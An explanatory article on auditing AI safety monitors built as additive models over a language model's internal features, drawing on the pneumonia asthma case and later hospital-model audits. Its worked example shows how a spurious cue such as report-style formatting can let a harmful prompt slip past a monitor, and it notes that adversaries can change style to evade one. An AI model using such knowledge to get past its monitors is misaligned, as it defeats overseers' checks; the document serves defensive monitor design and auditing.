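# Reading additive models of internal features to find spurious cues in AI safety monitors

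## Monitors, internal features, additive models and spurious cues

An AI safety monitor is a classifier that scores a language model's inputs, outputs or internal state for misbehaviour, such as deception, help with a harmful request or a fabricated claim. Developers train monitors on labelled examples, and a monitor can do well on these by relying on a spurious cue, such as a quirk of style that most of the harmful examples happen to share. One possible safeguard is to make the monitor an additive model, whose score is a sum of separate contributions, one for each named feature of the language model's internal state. A reviewer can then plot each contribution as a curve and look for any that make no sense. Few monitors take exactly this form so far. People have been reading additive models for longer in hospitals, and much of what is known about the method's strengths and failures comes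 from there.

### How a monitor reads a language model

The most obvious monitor is a second language model that reads the conversation. It can be accurate, but running a comparably capable model over every exchange could double the cost of the service. A cheaper monitor uses activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a list of activations, often thousands of numbers long. Developers train a small classifier, called a probe, on those lists, usually by logistic regression.

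Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how this works in a monitor for cyberattack requests at Google DeepMind. The simplest version takes each token's activations at one layer near the middle of the model, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. It averages these sums over all the tokens, adds a constant, and converts the total s into a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−s). If the score passes a threshold, the system can step in before the model answers. Training finds the weights that bring the scores as close as possible to the labels. The language model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe itself, and the best of the more elaborate probes roughly matched a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has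 since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini. However, existing designs trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, which is the sort of failure one would expect from a classifier that relies on something incidental in its training data.

Newer monitors are stronger but harder to interpret. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at the company Reflection AI. It takes in the activations at every token, carries a running memory of the conversation, and ends in the same logistic score. With false alarms limited to 5% on a set of harmless validation conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, against 72.7% for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text. It has about 350,000 adjustable numbers, none of them labelled with what it represents. A plain logistic probe has the same problem.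 Its score is already a sum of separate contributions, but a reviewer who knows that activation number 1,734 has a weight of 0.6 still doesn't know what the probe relies on.

### Internal features and their names

Single activations are hard to name because they tend to respond to several unrelated things. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a neuron that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by encoding each one as a combination of many neurons.

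A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo this packing. It rewrites a list of activations as a much longer list of features, of which few are active at once. Its first half, the encoder, multiplies the activations z by a matrix, adds constants and replaces every negative result with zero, which gives the long list h. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds an approximation ẑ of the original activations from h. Training minimises

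‖z − ẑ‖² + α · (the sum of the entries of h).

The left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises every active entry, so that most entries are zero for any given token, and α sets the strength of this penalty. Each entry is an internal feature. Shu and colleagues cite SAEs for the model Llama 3.1 8B with 32,000 and 128,000 entries, 8 and 32 times the number of activations.

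The autoencoder learns its features without being told what they should mean, and a language model typically names them afterwards. Researchers run a large body of text through the system, collect the passages on which a feature is most active, and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. They then score the description by how accurately a second language model can use it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. Another approach lists the words that the feature makes the model more likely to produce. Vague names are a known problem. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a project on generating feature explanations, uses a language model as a judge and warns it about descriptions such as "things" or "context words".

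A name can pass these checks and still be too broad. The passages that activate a feature show what it responds to, but not what it should respond to and misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, give the example of a "harmful requests" feature. Ideally it would be active on all harmful requests, but its top examples cannot show whether it is. They had a language model write new texts that resembled a feature's activating examples, and counted how often the feature was active on them. Of 1,347 features with high grades for interpretability, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges, who did not know which texts were which, found the missed texts almost as good a match as real activating examples, rating 79% of them indistinguishable, against 83% of the real ones. Most of the well-named features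 therefore responded to most of the new texts, but a minority missed many that their names would lead a reader to expect them to catch.

Names can also be wrong about what a feature detects, and the evidence on this point is worse. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied features that are much more active on written-out reasoning than on ordinary text, the usual basis for calling them "reasoning" features. They took the top 100 in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This alone raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For 248 of the remaining features, a language model then wrote text without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrases of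 real reasoning that did not. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down".

Ma and colleagues offer a simplified model of why this happens. A recurring word like "wait" occupies a single direction in the activations, whereas reasoning varies from one instance to the next and is spread thinly over many directions. The penalty on active entries therefore favors keeping the word over keeping the reasoning. Their results concern individual features selected by contrast, so reasoning may still be represented across many features together. But a reviewer who sees a curve labeled "reasoning" or "deception" should treat the label as a guess about the feature, and check the texts it was based on before drawing any conclusion about the monitor.

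### The additive model and its curves

An additive model, in full a generalized additive model or GAM, is a model whose score is a constant plus one separate function of each feature:

g(E[y]) = b0 + Σ f_j(x_j)

Here x_j is the value of feature j, f_j is the function for that feature, and b0 is the constant. For a monitor, the label y is 1 for misbehaviour and 0 otherwise, so its expected value E[y] is the probability p of misbehaviour. The link function g maps that probability to the sum. The sum can be any number but a probability must stay between 0 and 1, so classifiers use the logit link, g(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), which is the logarithm of the odds. Applying the sigmoid to the sum converts it back to a probability, as at the end of a probe.

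On this scale, a contribution of +1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, regardless of the other features. Its effect in percentage points depends on the starting score. It raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 1% to just under 3%.

In *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012) call f_j a shape function. It is the curve that gives one feature's contribution at each of its values. Shape functions can take any curved or straight form, which makes the model more accurate than a linear one. Each can be plotted because it depends on a single feature. The full set of curves, or of coefficients in a linear model, is the readout that a reviewer inspects.

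The most widely known modern version is the explainable boosting machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released as part of a free software package from Microsoft. It builds its curves in very small steps:

1. All curves start flat at zero. The algorithm takes the first feature and fits a tiny decision tree, which has access to that feature alone, to the errors that the model currently makes.
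2. It shrinks the tree's output by a small factor, the learning rate, and adds it to that feature's curve.
3. It recomputes the errors, moves to the next feature and does the same, returning to the first feature after the last.
4. It repeats the whole rotation, often thousands of times, until examples that it has held back show no further improvement.

Under the default settings in InterpretML's *Hyperparameters*, each tree has at most two leaves, and the learning rate for classification is 0.015. A two-leaf tree checks, for instance, whether a feature is above 0.8 and gives one number if it is and another if it isn't. Each tree therefore adds one shallow step to one feature's curve, and thousands of these steps together can approximate almost any shape. The finished curve is a lookup table, so the trees are no longer needed. Training in small steps, one feature at a time in rotation, also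 keeps the order of the features from mattering. With large steps, whichever feature came first would absorb most of any signal it shared with later ones.

The software has changed since 2019 in a way that may alter the curves. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, versions since February 2024 mix the plain rotation with "greedy" steps, which favour the features that currently offer the largest improvement. Setting one parameter to zero restores the pure rotation. Anyone comparing the curves of two monitors should check that both used the same setting. The program also fits 14 copies of the model on different portions of the data and averages them, and the differences between the copies give error bars for every curve.

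Restricting a model to separate curves need not reduce its accuracy much. Nori and colleagues compared models by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1.0 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed). In predicting people's income bracket, the explainable boosting machine and LightGBM, a black-box method, both reached 0.928, and logistic regression reached 0.907. In detecting credit-card fraud, logistic regression scored slightly higher than the explainable boosting machine, 0.979 against 0.975. But these datasets had between 13 and 30 features, while an SAE supplies tens of thousands, and someone has to choose which of them to include in the model before anyone can look at the curves. The software can also add pair terms, which are functions of two features shown as heat maps, when the effect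 of one feature depends on another.

Logistic regression is the special case in which every shape function is a straight line through zero. Substituting f_j(x_j) = w_j · x_j into the formula gives the definition of logistic regression, log(p/(1 − p)) = b0 + Σ w_j · x_j, where each coefficient w_j is the slope of a line. For a feature that is either on or off, the two models are equally expressive, because a line can pass through any two points. When the strength of a feature matters, the general additive model is more expressive, because a curve, unlike a line, can stay flat for weak activity and then jump. Linear classifiers on internal features are therefore restricted additive models, and experience with reading them is relevant to the method.

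Many tools produce similar-looking plots for models that are not additive. A partial dependence plot, for example, sets one feature to a chosen value in every example, averages the black-box model's predictions, and repeats this for other values. The resulting curve summarises the model's behaviour but leaves out whatever the averaging removes. A shape function is part of the model itself. Its height at a given value is the exact amount added to the sum for every input with that value, so a reviewer who has seen all the terms has seen the whole calculation. Flattening a shape function therefore changes the monitor, whereas redrawing a partial dependence plot changes no predictions.

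### Shortcuts, confounders and the limits of a curve

A spurious cue is a signal that predicts the label in the training data but does not indicate the misbehaviour. Some spurious cues are shortcuts, easy signals that a classifier learns in place of the intended property. For example, the word "wait" could be a shortcut for a classifier that is supposed to recognise reasoning. The word is common in written-out reasoning and rarer in direct answers, so the classifier can label many examples correctly by detecting it.

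Other spurious cues arise from a confounder, something that influences both a feature and the label, so that the two are correlated without the feature indicating the outcome. For example, a team might collect harmful prompts from a hacking forum, where people write in slang, and harmless ones from a company's help desk. The source is then a confounder, because it determines the label and also influences the style. Slang predicts harm in the training data, so a monitor can learn to rely on it as a shortcut, even though rewriting a request in polite English would not make the request any safer.

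A fitted curve cannot show whether a cue is spurious, because the fitting procedure uses only a table of features and labels. Suppose the fitted odds of misbehaviour rise with slang. People with bad intentions may really write that way everywhere, or the pattern may come only from the team's choice of sources. Either explanation could produce the same table, and therefore the same curve. To tell them apart, someone has to know how the data came about or collect different data.

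High accuracy on test data is not reassuring, because a test set from the same collection contains the same pattern. In *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) asked an audience whether a medical model trained on a million patients is safe to use if it reaches an AUC of 0.95. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) said that the answer depends on how the model is used. A model in which a history of chest pain lowers the predicted risk may serve a health insurer well, since the insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they normally get. A hospital deciding who gets care would need to repair the model first. Monitors also face a problem that hospitals mostly do not, because someone who wants to get past a monitor can change their style on purpose, and an association that was real among ordinary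 users then stops holding.

Research outside AI safety treats fitted curves with similar caution. In *SeqMaestro*, Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026) fit additive and other readable models to genetic sequences and treat their findings as hypotheses. They check whether a feature recurs in random subsets of the data, whether it predicts the outcome by itself, and whether accuracy drops without it. These checks guard well against chance, but a spurious cue could pass all of them because it is predictive in the data at hand. An intervention gives stronger evidence. Their additive model linked pausing by the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA to the base guanine just upstream of the pause. In an earlier experiment, biologists had inserted a stretch of DNA that yields no guanine in the transcript into a human gene, and the pausing disappeared. When they flipped the stretch, which brought guanine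 back into the transcript, the pausing returned.

### A worked example and the steps of an audit

Take a monitor with a constant of −2 and two internal features that are either on or off. One, with the name "harmful topic", adds 3 when it is active. The other, with the name "report-style formatting", adds −2.5. There are four possible scores:

| Active features | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | 12% |
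| Harmful topic | −2 + 3 = 1 | 73% |
| Harmful topic and formatting | −2 + 3 − 2.5 = −1.5 | 18% |
| Formatting | −2 − 2.5 = −4.5 | 1% |

With a threshold of 50%, the monitor flags a harmful prompt but lets the same prompt through once it has headings and numbered points. This flaw could easily go unnoticed with an ordinary test set. If only 2 in 100 harmful test prompts have such formatting, the flaw lowers the detection rate by two percentage points, which looks like noise. The effect of formatting is one of three numbers in the readout, so a reviewer can see that it divides the odds of misbehaviour by about 12 and cancels most of the evidence from the topic, even without a formatted harmful prompt to test.

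AUC could miss the flaw too. A formatted harmful prompt, at −1.5, still ranks above an unformatted harmless one, at −2, so AUC on those two groups is 1.0 even though the monitor flags none of the harmful prompts. If the topic feature is instead graded, with a straight line for its curve, and is only half active, it contributes 1.5. The formatted harmful prompt then drops to −3, or about 5%, and ranks below the harmless one.

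This doesn't prove that the −2.5 is a mistake, because people who format their prompts like reports may seldom mean harm. An audit of the monitor therefore requires more than inspection, and it has five steps.

1. Read every coefficient or curve, starting with the largest, and note where wide error bars mean that few examples support the shape.
2. Suspect the effects that have no good reason behind them. Caruana's advice for medical models is to beware of sudden jumps at round numbers, which almost always reflect human decisions or policies. With internal features, suspicion should extend to the name.
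3. Test the suspicion on a controlled test set, in which the suspected cue changes while the property of interest stays fixed, or the reverse. Here that means writing each harmful prompt once with the formatting and once without. A fall from 73% to 18% confirms that the formatting drives the score. If the score hardly moves, the feature probably responds to something other than its name suggests.
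4. Edit the model. InterpretML has functions that delete a term, scale it down or force its curve to run in one direction. Setting the −2.5 to zero gives a harmful prompt 73% in either format, with no retraining. Caruana recommends leaving suspect features in during training and editing them afterwards, when the effect is visible. InterpretML's documentation gives similar advice about forcing a curve's direction, because a constraint during fitting can lead the algorithm to compensate through a correlated feature.
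5. Retest on the controlled set and on ordinary data. The edit raises harmless formatted prompts from 1% to 12%, which is still well under the threshold. In a monitor with many more features, the same edit might do less to restore detection, or set off more false alarms, than the arithmetic for one curve suggests.

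## The pneumonia risk model that treated asthma as protective

The best-known case of people reading a model and finding a misleading effect comes from pneumonia care in the 1990s. It did not involve a language model, so it is evidence about monitors only by analogy. It also shows the method under favourable conditions, because the features were clinical findings such as age and blood pressure, which are far easier to interpret than a language model's internal features, and the team could consult doctors.

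### The study in the 1990s

A research team at the University of Pittsburgh wanted to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Hospital care cost 18 to 28 times as much as home care, and hospitals are risky for people with weak immune systems. The team planned to train a model on past patients to predict each new patient's chance of dying, so that doctors could admit only those at higher risk.

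Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight ways of building such a model. They used records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients had died. Clinicians chose 46 variables that might predict death. The methods included logistic regression, a neural network with about 600 weights, and a rule learner, which produces statements such as "if the patient is under 23 and blood oxygen is above 47.5, predict survival". For each model, the researchers took the patients with the lowest predicted risk and counted how many had died. Among the 30% with the lowest predicted risk, the death rate was below 1.5% for every model, and at every cut-off the eight models' death rates were within one percentage point of each other.

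On that measure the neural network had no clear lead. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) nevertheless describes it as the most accurate model, with an AUC about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's. The paper also cites a much wider gap on a second dataset, 0.86 against 0.77. Those figures match *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used data from 2,287 patients and predicted deaths, severe complications and certain intensive-care admissions. This wider gap probably exaggerates how much accuracy a readable model loses. Logistic regression had reached 0.83 with 1,200 training patients and fell to 0.77 with all 1,601, possibly because of how the researchers selected its variables. A set of 35 readable rules reached 0.85 on the same test patients.

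The rule learner also produced the study's most famous finding, that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team showed this rule to the project's doctors, who regarded asthma as a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay more attention to their breathing, so they would have sought help sooner. Hospitals would then have admitted most of them at once, possibly straight to intensive care. This fast, aggressive treatment could have pushed their death rate below the average.

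The team decided not to use the neural network on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by retraining the network without asthma patients, but they worried that the network had probably also learned similar patterns that the less accurate rule learner had missed. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also receive aggressive treatment, which could lead the network to rate them as low-risk and recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

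Caruana, who took part in the study, gave this account about twenty years later. The asthma rule does not appear in the 1997 comparison or in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), an earlier paper on the rule learner. That the network had learned the same thing is an inference, though a reasonable one. The team could have checked it without understanding the network's weights, by changing the asthma entry in some patients' records from "no" to "yes" and comparing the predictions, but they would have had to think of asthma first.

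### A true pattern and the wrong decision

Every patient in the main dataset had been in hospital. The model could therefore learn only one of these two quantities, and the admission decision depended on the other:

- P(death | features, the usual hospital care)
- P(death | features, treatment at home)

Cooper and colleagues acknowledged in 1997 that their approach assumes that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The ideal test would assign patients to home or hospital at random, but they rejected it as unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home. The assumption probably fails for patients with asthma.

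Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of asthma patients die when they get fast, intensive care, and that 20% would die at home. For everyone else the figures are 11% in hospital and 13% at home. A model trained on hospital records correctly rates the asthma patients as safer. A hospital that uses those ratings to decide whom to send home will then choose the asthma patients, whose risk of death rises by 15 percentage points at home, compared with 2 points for everyone else. More data from the same hospitals would only make the 5% estimate more precise. That would still be the right figure for an insurer, but it doesn't measure the risk of sending asthma patients home.

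In the 2005 study, Cooper and colleagues examined a threshold at which the network would have sent home 394 of 686 test patients. Only five of the 394 (1.3%) had a bad outcome, but 132 of them had actually been in hospital, and the researchers said they did not know how these people would have fared at home. They estimated that following the network could save about $1.5 billion a year in the United States, provided that outcomes stayed the same. They also cited a controlled trial with 1,743 patients, in which giving clinicians the output of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. The trial supports the general approach, but a good average result could still hide harm to a small group such as people with asthma.

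The extra care lies on the path from asthma to survival. People usually call it a hidden confounder, but a confounder influences the feature as well as the label, and care does not cause asthma. For someone reading the model, the problem is much the same. A variable missing from the features produces the association, which can vanish or reverse when that variable changes.

The doctors' explanation, that asthma patients got better care, is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on the pneumonia data. Asthma has also been associated with lower mortality in other diseases. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of COVID-19 patients in Spain, found 22% lower odds of death for people with asthma, and 27% lower odds when the analysis covered only those in hospital. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*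 found that among patients with severe sepsis, those with stable asthma had about 43% lower odds of dying in intensive care, after adjustment for other factors. The sepsis patients were all critically ill, so quicker admission to intensive care is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Patients in the middle of an asthma attack had about four times the odds of dying in intensive care, although that estimate is very uncertain. A single yes-or-no feature for asthma would average over these two groups, despite their opposite prospects. These studies cover different diseases, so they cannot settle what happened in the pneumonia data, but they suggest that better care is one of several possible explanations.

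### What the additive model revealed

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to the same 14,199 patients, using the same 46 features and the same split into 9,847 training and 4,352 test patients. They first fitted a curve for each feature, then added 10 of the 1,035 possible pair terms, for a total of 56 terms. The table gives the AUC of each method and the results for a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

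| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pair terms | 0.858 | 0.783 |

Random forests and boosted trees both combine many decision trees and are hard to read. On pneumonia, the additive models scored higher than both, though all five models were close. The table has no neural network, but a lead of 0.02 over logistic regression would put the earlier network at about 0.86, level with the best additive model. So on this problem, using a readable model sacrificed little or no accuracy.

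The term for asthma was negative, as the old rule would suggest, and so were the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The paper suggests that these patients, too, may have received earlier and more aggressive care, and says that the terms need investigation and probably repair. In the 2017 account, Caruana adds heart disease to the list. Nobody had noticed any of these effects other than asthma in the 1990s. The rule learner had not produced rules about chest pain or heart disease, and although Caruana believes the network had learned those effects, nobody could read it. This is the strongest evidence for reading an accurate additive model, because the team already knew about asthma but had not thought to look for the others. It also shows that reading a simple model is a poor substitute for reading the one that will make the decisions, since the rules were legible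 but left out most of the problem.

The chest pain term may be misnamed. The 1997 paper lists 17 patient-history variables for these data, and 16 of them match the 2015 list. The remaining variable is "history of chest pain" in 2015 but pleuritic chest pain in 1997, which is a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself often causes. If these are the same variable and the older name is right, the feature records a symptom of the current illness, and it is less convincing that a long-standing condition made these patients quicker to seek care. An imprecise name can therefore mislead a reader even in a table of 46 clinical findings, and the names of internal features are much less precise.

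The shape of the age curve has several possible explanations. The contribution is about −0.27 up to age 50, passes zero at around 70, and reaches +0.35 at 86, so an 86-year-old has nearly twice a 40-year-old's odds of dying, other things being equal. Caruana and colleagues suggest that a small jump at 67 may reflect retirement, with its changes in activity and health insurance. A second small jump, at 86, might mean that doctors treat the very old less aggressively, or it might be an accident of the data. They attribute a fall after 100 to overfitting, because few patients are over 95 and the error bars are wide. *GAM Changer (2021)*, which presents a tool for editing additive models, found the same drop among the oldest patients in two black-box models, where it was harder to detect.

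Some odd shapes came from the way the hospitals had recorded the data. The heart-rate curve is flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because no patient had a recorded value in that range. The database used zero for any normal or missing measurement, and 91% of patients had a zero. The flat section is therefore not evidence that differences in pulse within that range have no effect on risk. The researchers discovered the gap in the data because of the curve's shape.

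### Repairing the model

Caruana and colleagues say an expert can repair the asthma term by deleting it or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting the term leaves the average prediction roughly unchanged, because they shift every curve to average zero over the training patients and put the overall death rate into the constant.

Neither repair gives the asthma term an obviously correct value. Deletion gives a patient with asthma the same score as an otherwise identical patient without it, although the doctors thought asthma patients were at higher risk without hospital care. *Interpretability, Then What? (2022)*, a later paper on model editing, deleted the term from a pneumonia model and called the edit conservative for this reason. Redrawing the term requires an estimate of how much asthma raises the risk at home, which the hospital records cannot provide. *The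 Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence (2018)* mentions a third option, which is to retrain the model with an added feature for the missing information about earlier treatment. The asthma term would then probably turn positive without editing, but this works only if someone has recorded the information.

The 2015 paper proposes these repairs without measuring their effect, and the available test data would have been a poor way to measure it. Asthma patients in those hospitals did die less often, so a good repair could easily lower the AUC on that data. Deleting the asthma term might also remove less of the effect than it appears to, because related features such as wheezing can carry some of the same signal, as a later section discusses. The case is therefore good evidence that reading a model can expose a misleading effect, but much weaker evidence that editing the model removes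 it.

### Four thousand terms

The pneumonia model's 56 terms fit on a few pages. The readmission study tested whether the approach works at a much larger scale, with 195,901 training patients, 100,823 test patients and 3,956 features, including laboratory results, summaries of doctors' notes and earlier hospital stays. The finished model had 4,456 terms and matched boosted trees in accuracy, as the table shows.

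Caruana and colleagues showed the six terms that raised risk the most for each of three patients, instead of presenting the whole model. The first patient had a 93% predicted chance of returning to the hospital, mainly because of 40 earlier stays, 19 of them in the past year. For the second, also at 93%, all six terms were drugs, mostly ones that doctors give during aggressive cancer treatment. Together these terms added about 1.5 to the sum, which multiplies the odds by more than four. The third was a typical patient with a 9% risk. The paper reports that often fewer than 100 terms are relevant to any one patient.

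This explains individual predictions convincingly, but auditing is a different task. Asthma would not have appeared in such a display, because it lowers the predicted risk and the display showed only the terms that raised it. In a monitor, effects that lower the score let harmful requests through, so a reviewer would also have to check the terms that lower the score. Looking at individual cases also reveals a flaw only if the reviewer happens to pick a case that has it.

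Reading every term at one minute each would take about 74 hours. The paper recommends sorting the terms of a large model by importance, since usually only a few matter much. Ranking terms by how much the AUC drops without them favours common effects, so a cue that appears in one prompt out of fifty would be far down the list. The paper also mentions ranking terms by the largest contribution each can make to any single case, which seems better for finding rare but serious failures.

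The researchers found and explained some oddities among the thousands of curves. For example, having 100 to 200 outpatient visits in a year lowered the predicted risk, which they attributed to dialysis patients, who come in once or twice a week and get regular care. But the paper reports no systematic search, so it does not show how many misleading effects a reader of 4,456 terms would miss.

### What would replace medical knowledge

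People objected to the asthma effect because they already knew, from outside the data, that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Nothing in the rule or the curve showed that the effect was misleading.

A recent experiment suggests that this outside knowledge can matter more than having a readable model. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models on data from a stroke trial and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. In some copies they reversed the effect of an established risk factor, much as asthma was reversed in the pneumonia data. A language model that could only submit patient records and receive predictions found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. A short program found all 24, but Liu and Yang wrote it knowing what kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of ten factors known to worsen stroke outcomes.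 Such a list makes a reversed effect easy to detect even in a black box.

Nobody has a comparable list for the internal features of a language model. Medicine has independent evidence about asthma, but no body of research addresses whether report-style formatting should raise or lower the odds that a request is harmful. A language model could provide a first guess. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the pneumonia model's curve for creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function. GPT-4's output identified a fall in predicted risk at very high levels, where one would expect a rise, and gave two possible explanations, a shortage of such patients or more intensive care for them. A clinician judged the answer accurate and potentially useful. But GPT-4 could draw on a vast medical literature, and Bordt and colleagues still treat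 its answers as hypotheses for experts to verify.

A precise written definition of the misbehaviour can help an auditor recognise some of the spurious cues in a monitor. If a request counts as harmful because of what the answer would enable someone to do, formatting, politeness and spelling should have almost no effect on the score. A large coefficient on any of them, positive or negative, is suspicious.

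The auditor also needs to know how the examples were labelled, just as the doctors knew how hospitals treat asthma. Suppose a team labels old conversations as harmful if the language model's answer contained dangerous material. The model refused nearly all of the most blatant requests for weapons instructions, so those conversations count as harmless. A monitor trained on these labels could learn that a blatant request lowers the risk. That would be true of the old conversations, because refusals prevented harm as intensive care did for the asthma patients, but it would be disastrous to use it to decide which requests can skip the safeguards that produced the refusals. A reviewer who knew only the feature's name would see that the sign was odd, but would need to understand the labelling and the decision the score was meant to inform to work out why it was odd and whether it mattered.

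The auditor can build a controlled test set, but the doctors could not run an equivalent test because it would have meant sending asthma patients home to see how many died.

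## Later audits of hospital models, and whether readers notice the flaws

Later audits of hospital models have relied less on knowledge of one disease and more on the shapes of the curves. When hospital routine or record-keeping produces part of a pattern, the curve often has a recognisable oddity, such as a jump at a round number, a dip at the average value or a fall where the risk should keep rising.

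### Jumps at round numbers

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) looked for such shapes in the pneumonia data and in three releases of MIMIC, a collection of intensive-care records from a single hospital. The releases span three decades and contain 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays. An early version of the paper was titled *Death by Round Numbers* (2022).

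Among the pneumonia patients, the risk of death rises abruptly once systolic blood pressure falls below 80. In the intensive-care data it jumps at the ages of 50, 55, 60 and 80. Nothing much happens to a body on its 80th birthday, so the likelier cause is that doctors treat people differently on either side of a memorable number. A small model makes the argument precise. Let u(x) be the risk of death without treatment for patients with test result x, t(x) the risk with treatment, and q(x) the share of patients whom doctors treat. The records then contain a mixture:

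observed risk(x) = (1 − q(x)) · u(x) + q(x) · t(x)

In an invented example, doctors start treatment when a blood test reaches 4.0, and at this level 20% of untreated patients and 12% of treated patients die. If every doctor follows the rule, the risk curve drops from 20% to 12% at 4.0. If they follow it loosely, the share of patients treated, q, rises gradually and the curve has a hump instead of a cliff. There is no jump if treatment begins where the two risks are equal, so a drop suggests that treatment begins too late. Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight combinations of treatment effect and adherence to a rule, and obtained both cliffs and humps. The blood-pressure jump fits this explanation less well, because the risk is higher on the side where doctors presumably intervene more.

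The jumps at 50, 55 and 60 have faded in the newer MIMIC releases, while the one at 80 remains. A steep rise in risk with blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, has also shrunk. The paper attributes these changes to better treatment protocols, although the patients also changed over the decades. If this explanation is right, a model trained on the oldest records would still reflect rules that doctors no longer follow.

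### Curves that fall where the risk should rise

Creatinine rises as the kidneys fail. In the newest MIMIC release, the risk of death peaks at 3 to 5 mg/dL and then falls steeply, so patients with the worst readings appear safer than those with moderately bad ones. Sodium has a similar curve in all three releases. Risk rises above the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L, as expected, but starts to fall at 150, and patients above 155 have a lower risk than patients at 145. The asthma effect is probably the same phenomenon in a yes-or-no feature.

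The newest release also records treatments, so the researchers could check whether care changes at the same values. Use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis, climbs sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6. Above a sodium level of 150, doctors give more water and electrolytes. This is better evidence than there is for the asthma explanation, but it is still only a match between two curves. Very high creatinine could also be common among people on long-term dialysis, who may be more stable than someone whose kidneys recently failed. Lengerich and colleagues say establishing the cause would take prospective studies.

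The creatinine effect became stronger between the second and third releases. As treatment for the sickest patients improves, a model trained on their outcomes will rate them as lower risk, which makes it more dangerous to use the model to decide who needs treatment.

The paper also automates the search. One test replaces each step in a curve with a straight line and compares how probable the recorded outcomes are under the two versions. A second test checks for changes in the curve's direction but reports only peaks, because a valley usually marks the healthy range of a measurement, with danger on both sides.

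### Dips and spikes from missing values

*Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) reports a deep notch in a risk curve from the oldest of these MIMIC releases. The curve shows how predicted risk changes with the P/F ratio, which measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Values near 1,000 are healthy and low values are dangerous. The predicted risk falls as the ratio improves, but at about 323 it drops sharply and immediately rises again.

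Clinicians often skip this measurement when a patient is clearly breathing well, and 60% of the patients had no value. Whoever prepared the data filled in each missing value with the average of the recorded ones, 323.6. The model correctly learned that most patients with exactly this value do well. However, a patient whose ratio really is 323 has impaired lungs but gets the score of a healthy person. This barely lowers overall accuracy, because such patients are rare compared with the 60% who weren't measured.

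Editing the curve cannot repair this, because healthy and sick patients share one value and any height will be wrong for one group. Missing measurements need their own code, such as −1, and the model must then be retrained. The pneumonia model's heart-rate curve is easier to fix. Normal heart rates appear as zero in the database, which leaves the normal range empty, and the model assigns −0.04 at zero but +0.22 across that range. A hospital that records actual heart rates would get inflated risks for people with a normal pulse. An editor can correct this by lowering the curve across the empty range to about its level at zero.

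Chen and colleagues also wrote a detector that looks for unusually sharp bends in each feature's curve at the feature's average value. It flagged 4 of 13 continuous features, including heart rate, whose curve had a spike that the researchers had missed by eye. More sophisticated ways of filling in missing values can produce errors that are harder for a reader to see. Two methods that estimate each missing P/F ratio from the patient's other data also produced estimates that were too low, but these were spread between 0 and 800. This lowered the predicted risk for a much larger group of sick patients and left no notch at the average to reveal the error.

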